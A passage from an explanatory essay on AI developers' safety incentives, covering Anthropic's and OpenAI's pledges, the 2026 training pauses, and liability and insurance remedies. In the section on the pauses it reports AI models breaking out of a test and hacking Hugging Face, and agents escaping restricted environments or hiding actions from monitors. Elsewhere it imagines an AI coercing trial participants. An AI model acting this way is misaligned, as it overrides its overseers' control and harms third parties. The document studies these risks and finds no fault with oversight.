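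Money matters as well as time. Bengio told Obsolete that one problem is finding out how to build safe AI and the other is getting everyone to use the method. Safe AI may be slower and more expensive to build. He estimated that safety accounts for something like 97% of the cost of designing a drug. If the same were true of an AI system that cost $1 billion, a developer could save $970 million by leaving out the safety work. If leaving it out added a 1% risk of extinction, the stakes would be almost the same as in the earlier $1 billion launch. A completely selfish developer would skip the safety work, but one who gave other people more than a tiny weight would pay for it.

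Bengio, in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, compares AI companies that put profit before safety to fossil fuel companies and to drug makers before strict regulation. He also argues that if all companies and countries cooperated perfectly, they wouldn't have to solve alignment, because they could agree not to build anything they might fail to control. Developers who don't know how to make a system safe can still decide not to build it, and that decision depends on their motives and beliefs.

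### Who controls a system that obeys

If researchers solved alignment, the motives of the people in charge would matter more, because an obedient superintelligence would carry out their wishes, kind or cruel, while an uncontrollable one would ignore them. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* points out that an AI aligned with Stalin probably wouldn't bring about a utopia, and argues that the worst futures may come from fanatics with obedient AI. Althaus and Baumann imagine a dictator who uses AI and mind uploading to live and rule forever. Humanity would survive, but its prospects might be ruined.

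Obedient systems could also lead to extinction if they gave many people the power to destroy. Even if only one person in a million wanted to use that power, a million owners would probably include such a person, who could act unless the systems refused destructive orders or other people's systems could stop the attack. Some owners might also choose to set a system free. Bengio thinks a small minority of people would welcome AI overlords and might deliberately give a system the goal of preserving itself. Solving alignment would make it easier for these people to create the successor they want.

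Competition could undo good intentions even if every developer had them at the start. The argument applies Darwin's theory of natural selection to AI systems, which vary and spread when companies copy the ones that serve them best. A system that never breaks the law has fewer options than one whose only rule is not to get caught. If the less scrupulous system earns more, companies will use it more widely and build the next generation from it. After enough rounds, the most influential systems may be selfish, meaning that they spread at other people's expense, whether or not they intend anything. Some developers might still build altruistic systems, but the selfish ones would outcompete them.

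A good start would help little if unscrupulous systems multiply faster than others. If 1% of systems are unscrupulous and their numbers grow 10% faster than the others' each generation, they make up half of all systems after about 48 generations. If more considerate developers had kept the initial share to 0.1%, it would take about 72 generations. With a new generation every month, the delay would be about two years.

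But the 10% advantage depends on what customers buy and what the law punishes. If courts made companies pay heavily for their systems' crimes, the scrupulous systems might spread faster. People made dogs friendlier than wolves by choosing which animals to breed, and they could choose which AI systems to copy, at least while they remain in control. The argument is therefore a better reason to change what competition rewards than to give up on developers' motives.

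Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) argue in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that the greatest risks in the history of technology have come from people who used it to gain power and wealth, and that a "rogue human" with AI's help could do any given harm long before a rogue AI could. This argument is persuasive for fraud, oppression and many kinds of attack, but less so for extinction, which few people want and about which we can learn little from history.

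Lazar and colleagues also assumed that most signatories of the 2023 statement on extinction risk thought runaway AI was still some way off. That is harder to assume now that MIRI's researchers won't rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two. They wrote that if any signatories did think existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the industry leaders among them should immediately shut down their data centres and hand everything over to governments.

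## What AI companies have said and done

The leading AI companies haven't shut down their data centres, although many of their leaders say they fear human extinction. The companies have made safety promises, withdrawn some of them, and paused parts of their training for days or weeks. Their conduct is evidence of how much they care about other people, but a company can do the same thing out of care, for profit or under pressure. OpenAI might pause its training to protect strangers, to avoid another embarrassing hacking incident, or to stop its researchers from resigning.

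An act is stronger evidence that a company is considerate if a selfish company would have been less likely to do it. Suppose someone thinks a company is equally likely to be considerate or selfish, and then sees it pause after a public scandal. If a considerate company would pause in 90% of such cases and a selfish one in 60%, the chance that this company is considerate rises only from 50% to 60%. Suppose instead that the company gives up a large sum when nobody is watching, which half of considerate companies would do but only 5% of selfish ones. The chance then rises from 50% to 91%. Promises are weaker evidence, at least until the company has to give up a lot to keep them. People within a company also disagree, so an act may only reflect who won the argument.

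### What insiders said in September 2026

Jacob Coxon announced on 8 September that he was leaving Anthropic, after three years of doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic. In posts quoted by TheWrap (2026), he wrote that people who build AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade". The Associated Press reported that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

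Coxon criticised OpenAI and Anthropic for different reasons. He wrote that many people at OpenAI haven't taken in how much is at stake, while people at Anthropic have, but believe they must build advanced AI first because nobody else will act responsibly. If he is right, OpenAI's fault is closer to carelessness and Anthropic's to racing, and neither is quite selfishness.

Two of his former colleagues publicly agreed with him. Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. He said the risk from present models is low, but he worries about superintelligence arising from AI systems that improve themselves. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning such a system and wasn't clearly on track to have one. Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's research on supervising advanced AI, wrote that more senior employees are generally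 more worried. He said developers continue anyway because of commercial incentives and a belief that they are racing against less responsible developers.

Marks didn't say how much each reason matters, and the two are hard to separate. A company needs money to stay ahead of rivals it thinks are dangerous, and wanting the money also gives it a reason to think they are dangerous. Hubinger and Marks both work on safety, and Marks said he hoped his work would reduce the risk, so staying in their jobs doesn't mean they would accept a 10% chance of extinction for a salary.

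The three statements are fairly good evidence that the fear is real, because they were awkward for a company about to sell shares to the public. They are weaker evidence of how many people share it, because all three men had worked at Anthropic. Coxon was also trying to persuade other researchers to demand change, which may have led him to overstate how many agreed with him.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, gave another reason to continue. In a passage that Willison (2026) quoted the day before Coxon resigned, he argued that people will need powerful, aligned AI to defend themselves against other AI. But he warned against using this as an excuse for recklessness and called the idea of racing forward at all costs absurd.

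### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It was the first framework of its kind from an AI company, and eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund on the blog of the research group GovAI. Anthropic promised that if a model reached a certain level of dangerous ability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, the company would put stricter safeguards in place. If it couldn't do so in time, it would pause development and release.

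The promise always had an exception. In the 2023 version, Anthropic said it might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as if a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help prevent it. The second version allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of the danger thresholds without equivalent protection. Many people still thought the promise was binding, and Williams and Freund say Anthropic failed to correct them.

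On 24 February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the pledge. Announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) described three problems:

- Tests couldn't settle whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high either.
- American politics had turned against regulation, so the company couldn't count on governments to make its rivals do the same.
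- Some of the strictest safeguards were beyond any single company. RAND had described the security needed to keep out the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

The central argument in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) is that if one developer pauses while others carry on with weak protections, the least careful developers set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do useful safety research. A developer would reason this way if it thought that a rival was very likely to launch and that the rival's system was more dangerous than its own. One executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor.

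Anthropic conceded that the situation it feared hadn't yet arisen. It gave up the promise before keeping it had become very expensive, so nobody will know whether the company would have kept it at that point. A considerate company might do this to avoid misleading people about what it would do in a crisis, while a selfish one might do it to avoid the expense.

Motivated belief was another of Anthropic's reasons for removing the required pause. If crossing a threshold would force a company into a costly pause, its staff have an incentive to decide that the model hasn't crossed it. Removing the requirement should make them more honest about the danger, but it also removes the planned response to it.

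Anthropic still promises to hold back in some circumstances. The table summarises the appendix on competitors in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). In the first two rows, a "highly capable" system is roughly one that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that doubles the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
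|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a highly capable system, and clearly no competitor is close | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Every competitor with such a system, or close to one, has strong safety measures | To match or exceed them, delaying if necessary |
| One competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at a similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

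Anthropic says it fears a situation different from these, in which careless rivals are close behind. In that case it promises only to "strongly consider" pausing. It also admits that it often won't know enough about its competitors to tell which situation it is in.

Williams and Freund point out that the starting point has changed. Anthropic's old policy was to begin with strict safeguards and relax them only if competitors didn't match them. It now begins with weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if competitors strengthen theirs, or if it has a clear lead. The first move matters here, as it does for the copying strategies in the simulated race, because two companies that copy each other will stay strict if both start strict and lax if both start lax. The comparison is a little unfair to Anthropic, which kept its existing safeguards and dropped only the stricter ones it had planned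 for later.

Williams and Freund at first disliked Anthropic's new policy but came to see it more favourably. They already doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, and they think it is better to be honest about this than to keep a promise that nobody will follow. They also welcome its new risk reports, due every three to six months, which cover some models that it uses only internally and explain why it decided to proceed. But they doubt that a report admitting to an unacceptable risk would cause as much alarm as a pause would. Anthropic also sets its own goals and judges its own progress. They worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

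Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, was harsher. The institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector* quotes her as saying that Anthropic was dropping the "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself. She also thinks Anthropic's policies have always focused too much on distant catastrophes and too little on the harm that chatbots do now.

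### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published a statement titled "MisAnthropic". Its signatories declared that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and urged people to reject what they called its reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good. The National counted at least 80 signatories that day. They included the Turing Award winner Judea Pearl, the physicist Max Tegmark, and Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology. Mint also lists two Nobel laureates, the economist Oliver Hart and the physicist Sheldon Glashow. The signatories disagree about whether AI development should speed up or slow down.

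Their main charge was that Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first. The company's own statements strongly support both parts of the charge. Anthropic had warned that small faults in its models could compound as the models build their successors, "until we lose control of them", in a statement quoted in PauseAI's *Anthropic calls for an AI pause over safety concerns*. But in its share sale filing, the company described a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of its Claude model helps to build the next. Mint reported that by September Claude was responsible for more than 90% of the company's code contributions. The share sale raised $81.3 billion and valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion.

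The signatories also accused Anthropic of undercutting its own safety pledges and lobbying for self-serving regulation. The first charge is true of its promise to pause, while the second is harder to judge. Critics have interests too, and one signatory, Igor Babuschkin, co-founded the rival developer xAI. That doesn't make the charges false, but it is a reason to examine the critics' motives in the same way as Anthropic's.

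Anthropic didn't immediately respond to The National, but in October its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had answered a similar list of complaints from the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, sets out both lists. Calvin's included $500 billion in deals for computing power, heavy spending to speed up AI research, and the dropped pledge. He also objected to the company saying, after AI firms gave voluntary commitments to the White House, that "you can't do safety from second place".

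Amodei replied by listing sacrifices Anthropic had made. It had backed SB 53, a California AI safety law, delayed the release of its Mythos model, filtered biology questions very strictly, refused to sell to companies based in China, and given 5% of its stock to a fund for public benefit. thezvi accepts that these were large sacrifices and doubts that any of them was a scheme, but thinks other considerations forced the company to act in several cases.

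Amodei also listed Anthropic's clash with the American military. In February 2026 the company refused to give the armed forces unrestricted access to its AI. The government labelled it a supply chain risk and told federal agencies to stop using Claude. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, adds that OpenAI then signed its own deal with the Department of War, and that some users left ChatGPT for Claude in protest.

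Anthropic probably gained some customers by defying its government, but it could hardly have relied on that beforehand. The defiance is among the best evidence that the company will accept a real loss on principle. However, the dispute was about military uses of AI rather than extinction, and in the same month the company gave up its promise to pause.

### OpenAI's charter and its owners

OpenAI said in its 2018 charter that its primary duty was to humanity. It worried that the last stage of AGI development might become a race with no time for safety. It said that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

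In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a developer who keeps a promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival has no enmity towards that rival, and so no reason to cut safety to beat it. But OpenAI would judge for itself whether a rival was safety-conscious, and a company that wants to keep competing can nearly always find fault with a rival. The promise was also easy to make in 2018, when OpenAI had little business to give up.

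*Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published that April, sets out the current approach of OpenAI's chief executive and his company. It does not repeat OpenAI's 2018 promise, though leaving the promise out isn't the same as formally withdrawing it. Altman did write that OpenAI expects periods when it will need to work with governments and other AGI developers to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". That would be an agreement among several developers to wait, whereas in 2018 OpenAI offered to give up its own chance of winning.

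OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and added a for-profit business in 2019. The business limited investors' profits to 100 times the value of their original stakes, and anything above that would have gone to the nonprofit. In October 2025, OpenAI completed a restructuring that removed the limit, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*.

Such a limit matters most in the case under debate, where AGI brings enormous profits, because ordinary profits would never reach it. Suppose AGI turns an investor's $1 billion stake into $500 billion. The investor would keep $100 billion with the limit and all $500 billion without it. Removing the limit would therefore lead someone who cares only about the money, and weighs it against a fixed personal loss, to accept up to five times as much risk.

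Investors had pushed OpenAI to restructure. In *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, Gioino (2026) explains that they gave the company $6.6 billion in 2024 that would turn into debt unless it did. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26% of the company, Microsoft owns 27%, and staff and other investors own the rest. Gioino also found that OpenAI had removed all mention of safety from the mission statement in its tax filing. Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor at Tufts University, thinks it will now be hard to hold the boards accountable for safety.

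OpenAI's critics nevertheless won some protections. The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions before they agreed not to object to the restructuring. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) calls the result a substantial improvement on the original plan, though still contrary to OpenAI's charitable purpose. The foundation has more power than its 26% stake suggests, because it can halt the release of a model and because directors must put the mission ahead of shareholders' interests when they make decisions about safety and security.

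But after OpenAI's recapitalization, nearly the same people sat on the boards of the foundation and the company. The exception was Zico Kolter, head of the safety committee, who had to stay off the company's board. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists a further requirement that at least two of the foundation's directors, including the head of that committee, be independent of the company's board within a year. Two directors who object can't do much if the rest also run the company. OpenAI's legal duties are now stronger than an ordinary company's, but most of the people who must enforce them also sit on the board those duties are meant to restrain.

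### The training pauses of 2026

In July 2026 several of OpenAI's models broke out of an internal test and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed incidents of its own that month. Both companies later said they had stopped some of their training.

| Company | Made public | What it paused | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 18 August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks |
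| Anthropic | Around 1 September | Some training of unreleased models | Several weeks |
| OpenAI | Late September | Training of its most advanced models | 11 days, until 1 October |

OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its largest planned training run was still on hold, and that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the company's "critical" threshold for hacking ability. It reported great cost and delays to its research. Its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as what it monitors. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning*, Altman said that the whole field would have to agree on safety standards, but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime".

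That is almost the opposite of the reason Anthropic gave for dropping its pledge. A few days earlier, Anthropic had said that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary, as Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports. It then revealed that it had paused some training for several weeks after incidents reported in late July, so the pause may well have been under way when it said one was unnecessary.

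Axios quotes Andrew Freedman, head of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, who thought OpenAI was making a legitimate effort to avoid releasing misaligned models. He also said that more of its researchers would leave without a pause. The company had recently lost its head of safety systems and several other people who worked on safety or ethics. Concern for safety and pressure to keep staff would then both have been reasons to pause, and outsiders cannot tell which one decided the matter.

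*“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, quotes online commenters who asked how anyone outside OpenAI could check its account of the two-week pause in frontier model training. One wondered whether safety pauses would become the standard explanation for training runs that had gone badly. The report also says that OpenAI's revenue rose from $5.7 billion in the first quarter of the year to $6.7 billion in the second, well behind Anthropic's, and that investors were disappointed.

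Those figures give a rough idea of what the pause cost. If all of that growth came from new models, a two-week delay would postpone about $150 million of quarterly revenue. Someone who put a weight of only one in 5,000 on others would pay that much to lower the risk of extinction by a thousandth of a percentage point. A selfish company might also pay it to avoid another incident like the one at Hugging Face. A short pause is therefore consistent with caring about strangers, but a company could also pause while caring very little about them.

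The companies didn't always use their pauses for publicity, which counts slightly against the idea that the pauses were for show. Anthropic had paused for several weeks before it announced this, and OpenAI's September pause began about five days before it told the public. OpenAI took longer to disclose that it had started again. It resumed training on 1 October and disclosed this on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

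OpenAI used the September pause to look for weaknesses. It had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted research environments, and they found previously unknown flaws that let them reach the internet. The company says it fixed these before it resumed. Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, had separately found a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told them it had repaired all the flaws affecting its live safeguards, but they hadn't verified this.

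Both companies acted after something had already gone wrong. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, called the pauses a good first step but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing" across the industry instead of ad hoc decisions. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies, including Amodei and Pachocki, had asked the American government to help create a way to slow AI development if necessary. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed their letter within hours.

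There is less evidence by which to judge Google DeepMind. It adopted a similar safety framework within months of Anthropic's 2023 policy. Like Amodei, its chief executive has suggested that no single company can slow down without help from regulators. Almost 200 Google employees signed the July letter. However, Google DeepMind wasn't among the companies that had announced a training pause by early September. It may have had fewer incidents, paused quietly, or been less willing to stop.

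### Whether the warnings are marketing

When a company says that its product might kill everyone, it also implies that the product is extremely powerful. Many people therefore suspect that the warnings are advertising, or a way to get rules that suit the largest companies. The suspicion grew in September 2026, when Altman and Amodei called for regulation and independent testing shortly before their companies hoped to sell shares.

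The Associated Press's *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026) reports several criticisms of the companies' warnings. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the financial data company PitchBook, thinks the large companies are building "a moat" to keep out smaller competitors, citing safety as the reason. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, says that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms, such as the use of AI to kill people in war. Conrad Stosz, who once led the American government's AI testing centre, says the companies want to set the terms of their own audits and pick the auditors, and aren't asking for more oversight from the centre.

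The companies replied that their actions support their words. Anthropic said it had called for regulation for years, and OpenAI pointed to its pause.

There is a good argument that the fear is sincere. If warnings of extinction helped to sell AI, the heads of the biggest technology companies should be making them too, but most have played down the danger. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called the fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid in 2016, and Jeff Bezos of Amazon called it "overhyped" in 2018. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about AGI. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that AI developers need, compared AI to a microwave oven.

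The timing of the early warnings also suggests that they were sincere. Altman wrote in February 2015, months before he helped to found OpenAI, that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He sounded less worried as the company grew, although warnings meant to increase sales would have been more useful then. In 2023 he said he didn't think everyone would go extinct, and he didn't mention extinction in a September 2024 essay on AI's future.

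The comparison with the big technology companies isn't conclusive. Microsoft and Amazon already had enormous businesses and little need for dramatic claims, while a new company that needs billions from investors might gain from making them. By September 2026, leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic were issuing warnings again, just when they needed new shareholders. An investor might take a warning about extinction as a promise of huge profits, but also as a reason for governments to shut the company down.

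A better test of whether the warnings are marketing is to compare what executives say in public and in private. If the warnings were marketing, executives would sound more frightened in public than in private. Coxon reported that they choose sensible-sounding words for the press, but that he had heard the same people express fear privately. Another employee of a leading AI company, who had discussed the subject in private with most of the important people, said that their concern was usually genuine. Neither account is independent, but both come from people in a position to know.

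Sincere people can still use their fear to get favourable rules. In autumn 2026 somebody leaked a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had drafted for members of Congress, which would have overridden parts of state law. Calvin thought the bill also made it far too hard for the government to block a dangerous system. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's work with the federal government, replied that national rules should override state law only if they are very strong, and that the company would revise the wording. thezvi argued in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that the draft was not very strong.

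The bill would also have let the government ask a court to block a dangerous model. A company that only wanted to avoid regulation would be unlikely to propose that. Anthropic seems to want real rules that it can accept, but these may be weaker than the rules that people with no stake in the company would choose.

Developers may sincerely fear the danger without being considerate. A company that warned of the danger while privately thinking it was nonsense would be deceiving people, but it wouldn't knowingly be gambling with their lives. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 over similar concerns and advised Coxon before he resigned, takes the warnings seriously but is still suspicious of the companies. He told the Associated Press that all the talk was a way to "dissipate and redirect" the political will to address the danger.

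### How the companies score

The table applies the six marks of a considerate developer to the two companies with the fullest records.

| Mark | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Counts everyone's interests | Filters biology questions strictly, mostly to protect strangers | Has a legal duty to put its mission first in safety decisions |
| Measures the risk | Yes, and publishes risk reports | Yes, and has added monitoring and attack tests |
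| Seeks consent | Asks for regulation | Says democratic processes should settle key decisions |
| Is open | Lets staff criticise it, but redacts its reports | Reported its incidents, but took three weeks to say it had resumed training |
| Stops at a large loss | Defied the military, but dropped its pause pledge | Has paused twice, briefly |
| Accepts outsiders' judgement | Lets reviewers criticise it but not stop it | Lets its foundation stop a release, but the two boards were nearly identical |

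Both companies measure risk well, but a selfish company would do much of the same work, because a model that hacks strangers brings lawsuits. Anthropic's biology filters are slightly better evidence of concern for others, because they must annoy some paying customers, and most of the people they protect will never buy anything from the company. But the filters also serve Anthropic's own interests, since it might not survive the scandal if someone made a weapon with Claude's help.

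Anthropic promises not to use contracts to stop staff from raising safety concerns, and Hubinger and Marks both criticised the industry in public while working there. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. That honesty was against OpenAI's interests if nobody else would have found out, but Hugging Face and the researchers at Transluce, the evaluation group where Stosz works, might well have made some of it public anyway.

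Neither company has given a veto to outsiders who have no stake in it. Under Anthropic's policy, outside experts must review some of its risk reports, and a separate trust that helps govern the company can approve the choice of reviewers. The reviewers can publish their criticism, but Anthropic decides what to do about it. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, didn't get early access to Claude Mythos 5.1, according to a Financial Times report cited in City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push*.

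Both companies are weakest on consent. Altman wrote in his principles that AI laboratories alone shouldn't make the key decisions about AI, and Anthropic would like third parties to judge whether developers' systems are safe. But President Trump said in September that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes", according to The Korea Herald's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models* (2026). A company loses little by asking for limits from a government that has already refused to impose them. It would lose much more by keeping to those limits on its own in the meantime, and Anthropic says in its policy that it cannot commit to this.

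## Rules that make developers pay for the risks they create

A company that won't keep to strict limits voluntarily might do so if a law held its rivals to them too. A law can also change what a selfish company wants to do. Economists' usual remedy for an externality is to charge whoever causes the harm for all of it. If factory owners have to pay for the washing they dirty, they will fit a filter if it costs less than paying for the damage, even if they care nothing for their neighbours.

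In principle, the same charge would make a selfish developer decide like someone whose weight on others is 1. In the earlier example, where a launch gains the developer $1 billion and adds a 1% risk of extinction, the full charge would be $80 trillion if each life is valued at $1 million. No developer could pay that, but any charge with an expected cost to the developer of more than $1 billion would be enough to stop the launch. The difficulty, as Forrest pointed out, is that extinction would leave nobody to collect the money.

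### Liability and the judgment-proof problem

The law already makes people pay for many of the harms they cause. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) showed that this stops working properly for harms far smaller than extinction, because nobody can pay more than they own. Someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000. An electricity company with $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, and then spend too little on running it safely.

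In Shavell's model, spending *x* on care lowers the probability of an accident, *p*(*x*). Society does best when the developer makes this total as small as possible:

*x* + *p*(*x*) × harm

A developer who must pay for any accident, but owns less than the harm, instead minimises roughly

*x* + *p*(*x*) × assets

Suppose an AI company worth $10 billion has a system with a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, and $80 million of safety work would halve that chance. The work is worth $5 billion to the public. It saves the company only half a percent of $10 billion, or $50 million, so a selfish company doesn't do it.

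Shavell found that the problem is milder under *negligence* rules, which make people pay only if they failed to take proper care. If a court would count the $80 million of work as proper care, the company avoids all liability by doing it. That saves it 1% of $10 billion, or $100 million, so the work becomes worthwhile.

But the court has to know what proper care is. The law professor Gabriel Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, points out that after a car accident, courts ask whether the driver was speeding or texting, not whether they needed such a large car. An AI company that had run all the standard tests would probably escape liability, even if its engineers knew that the safeguards were likely to fail. Weil therefore wants strict liability, which applies however careful the developer was. American law already applies it to people who blast with dynamite or keep tigers.

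Strict liability makes developers pay for the risk that remains after they have taken every known precaution, which might persuade them not to launch at all. But it also brings back the weaker incentive in the $10 billion example, and neither rule can make anyone pay for extinction.

### Damages for near misses

Weil proposes charging developers for catastrophes that their AI systems could have caused but didn't. Suppose a drug company uses an AI system to run a clinical trial, and the system deceives and coerces people into taking part. Some of them fall ill and sue. Ordinary damages would cover only their illnesses. Weil would add *punitive damages*, a sum on top of compensation, for the much larger disaster that the same kind of misalignment could have caused. Hugging Face might have had a case of this kind after OpenAI's models hacked it in July 2026.

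*How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, also by Weil, gives a formula for what each victim would receive:

punitive damages = *N* × (victim's loss / all victims' losses) × relative link to the catastrophe

Here *N* is the expected harm for which nobody could sue. If a system had a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction, *N* would be a millionth of the value of everyone's lives, or $8 billion at $1 million a life. A victim who suffered $1 million out of $100 million in total losses would get 1% of *N*, or $80 million. The last term adjusts the award according to how much the precautions that would have prevented this injury also reduce the catastrophic risk. If they reduce it half as much as the average for such injuries, the victim gets $40 million.

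Without that adjustment, companies might learn to prevent embarrassing incidents but do nothing about the larger danger. Weil accepted this worry in the comments on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*.

The scheme also works only if near misses are much more common than catastrophes. If there are 1,000 near misses for each catastrophe, Weil calculates, punitive damages can cover a disaster 1,000 times as large as the most a company and its insurers could pay. If there are only ten, the limit is ten times that amount. For a company that could pay $1 trillion, the limits are $1,000 trillion and $10 trillion. Both are below the cost of extinction, which is $8,000 trillion even at the lower value of life.

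Punitive damages may still be enough to stop a selfish developer, because the expected charge only has to exceed what the launch is worth to them. If the $1 billion launch has a 10% chance of leading to a near miss and a $20 billion award, the developer expects to pay $2 billion and cancels it. Punitive damages would fail completely if the catastrophe were the first sign of trouble. If near misses turn out to be unlikely, Weil would consider making developers get approval before release, as drug companies must.

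A jury would also have to decide how likely extinction had been, and choosing one in a thousand instead of one in a million would raise the damages from $8 billion to $8 trillion. Weil suggests that safety researchers could test a model for the abilities and tendencies that each route to disaster requires. But experts who have studied the question for years still disagree enormously about the risk, and two juries could easily reach very different numbers.

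American law would have to change too. Courts award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and they have never based them on harm that didn't occur. Weil thinks legislatures are more likely than courts to make both changes. Legislatures could also announce the rules in advance, whereas courts have to wait for a case, and AI might advance too quickly for that. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung give lawsuits a smaller role and see liability mostly as a "gap-filler" until proper regulation arrives. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) is a reply to them.

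### Compulsory insurance

A government could require developers to insure themselves for more than they own. Suppose the $10 billion company has to buy cover for the whole $1 trillion. At a 1% risk, a fair premium is $10 billion. If the insurer can see that the company has done the $80 million of safety work, the premium drops to $5 billion, so even a selfish company will do the work.

If the insurer can't tell whether the company has taken care, it charges the same premium either way. The company has no reason to take care, since the insurer pays for everything. It may be more reckless than it would be without insurance, when it would have its own $10 billion to lose. Shavell's example is a nuclear operator whose insurer can't judge how well the operator trains its staff. An AI insurer would have similar trouble, because current tests can't reliably show what a model will do after release.

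Weil wants developers to carry more insurance as their systems become more capable. A developer who badly wants to believe a system is safe would then have to convince an insurer, who gains nothing from the launch itself and would lose money by wrongly agreeing.

Insurers, however, have no more reason than developers to worry about extinction. They would never have to pay a claim for it, so competition between them should push the price of covering it towards zero. Insurance makes extinction less likely only if the precautions that prevent ordinary disasters also prevent extinction.

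Few insurers could pay $1 trillion in any case. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a proposal under which the leading AI companies would jointly pay whatever damages one of them couldn't afford, with riskier companies paying a larger share. This arrangement, which Lawfare calls *shared residual liability*, would give every company a financial reason to care whether its rivals were reckless.

The formula for the shares might use each company's computing power and AI revenue, much as American bank regulators use financial measures to charge banks for deposit insurance. If it used only those two measures, a company that tested its models more thoroughly would not pay less. Pooling also has a limited effect on the total that can be paid. When a commenter suggested spreading liability among a company, its programmers and its operators, Weil replied that this would increase the largest payable amount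 less than tenfold.

### A deposit before launch, or a share for the loser

Collecting money from developers before a launch avoids relying on lawsuits, which no one could bring after human extinction. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* proposes that developers deposit a large sum with an independent custodian and lose it if they launch without a safety certificate. It also proposes giving the loser part of the winner's prize.

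In the earlier example from this model, a catastrophe costs each of two players $9 trillion. A player gains by going first once AGI is worth $100 billion, but the two players would gain together only if it were worth at least $2.1 trillion. The table shows how far each remedy closes this gap, calculated with Tan's formulas.

| Deposit | Loser's share of the prize | AGI value at which going first pays |
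|---|---|---|
| None | None | $100 billion |
| $1 trillion | None | $211 billion |
| $18 trillion | None | $2.1 trillion |
| None | 25% | $200 billion |
| None | 45% | $1 trillion |
| None | 47.6% | $2.1 trillion |
| $1 trillion | 45% | $2.1 trillion |

A deposit that closes the gap on its own must be exactly twice the loss that a catastrophe causes each player, because a launch endangers both of them. Tan admits that nobody could post that much. Combining the two remedies is more promising because it reduces how much of each is needed. In the last row, a deposit of $1 trillion is enough if the loser also gets 45% of the prize.

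The size of the required deposit also depends on when the developer loses it. In Tan's formula, the developer loses it only if the system turns out to be unsafe, which happens 10% of the time. Under the written proposal, anyone who launches without a certificate loses it, whether or not anything goes wrong. Because that loss is certain, $1.8 trillion would deter a developer as much as $18 trillion does in the formula. A certified developer would lose nothing, so the scheme would depend on how well the certifier judged safety and resisted pressure.

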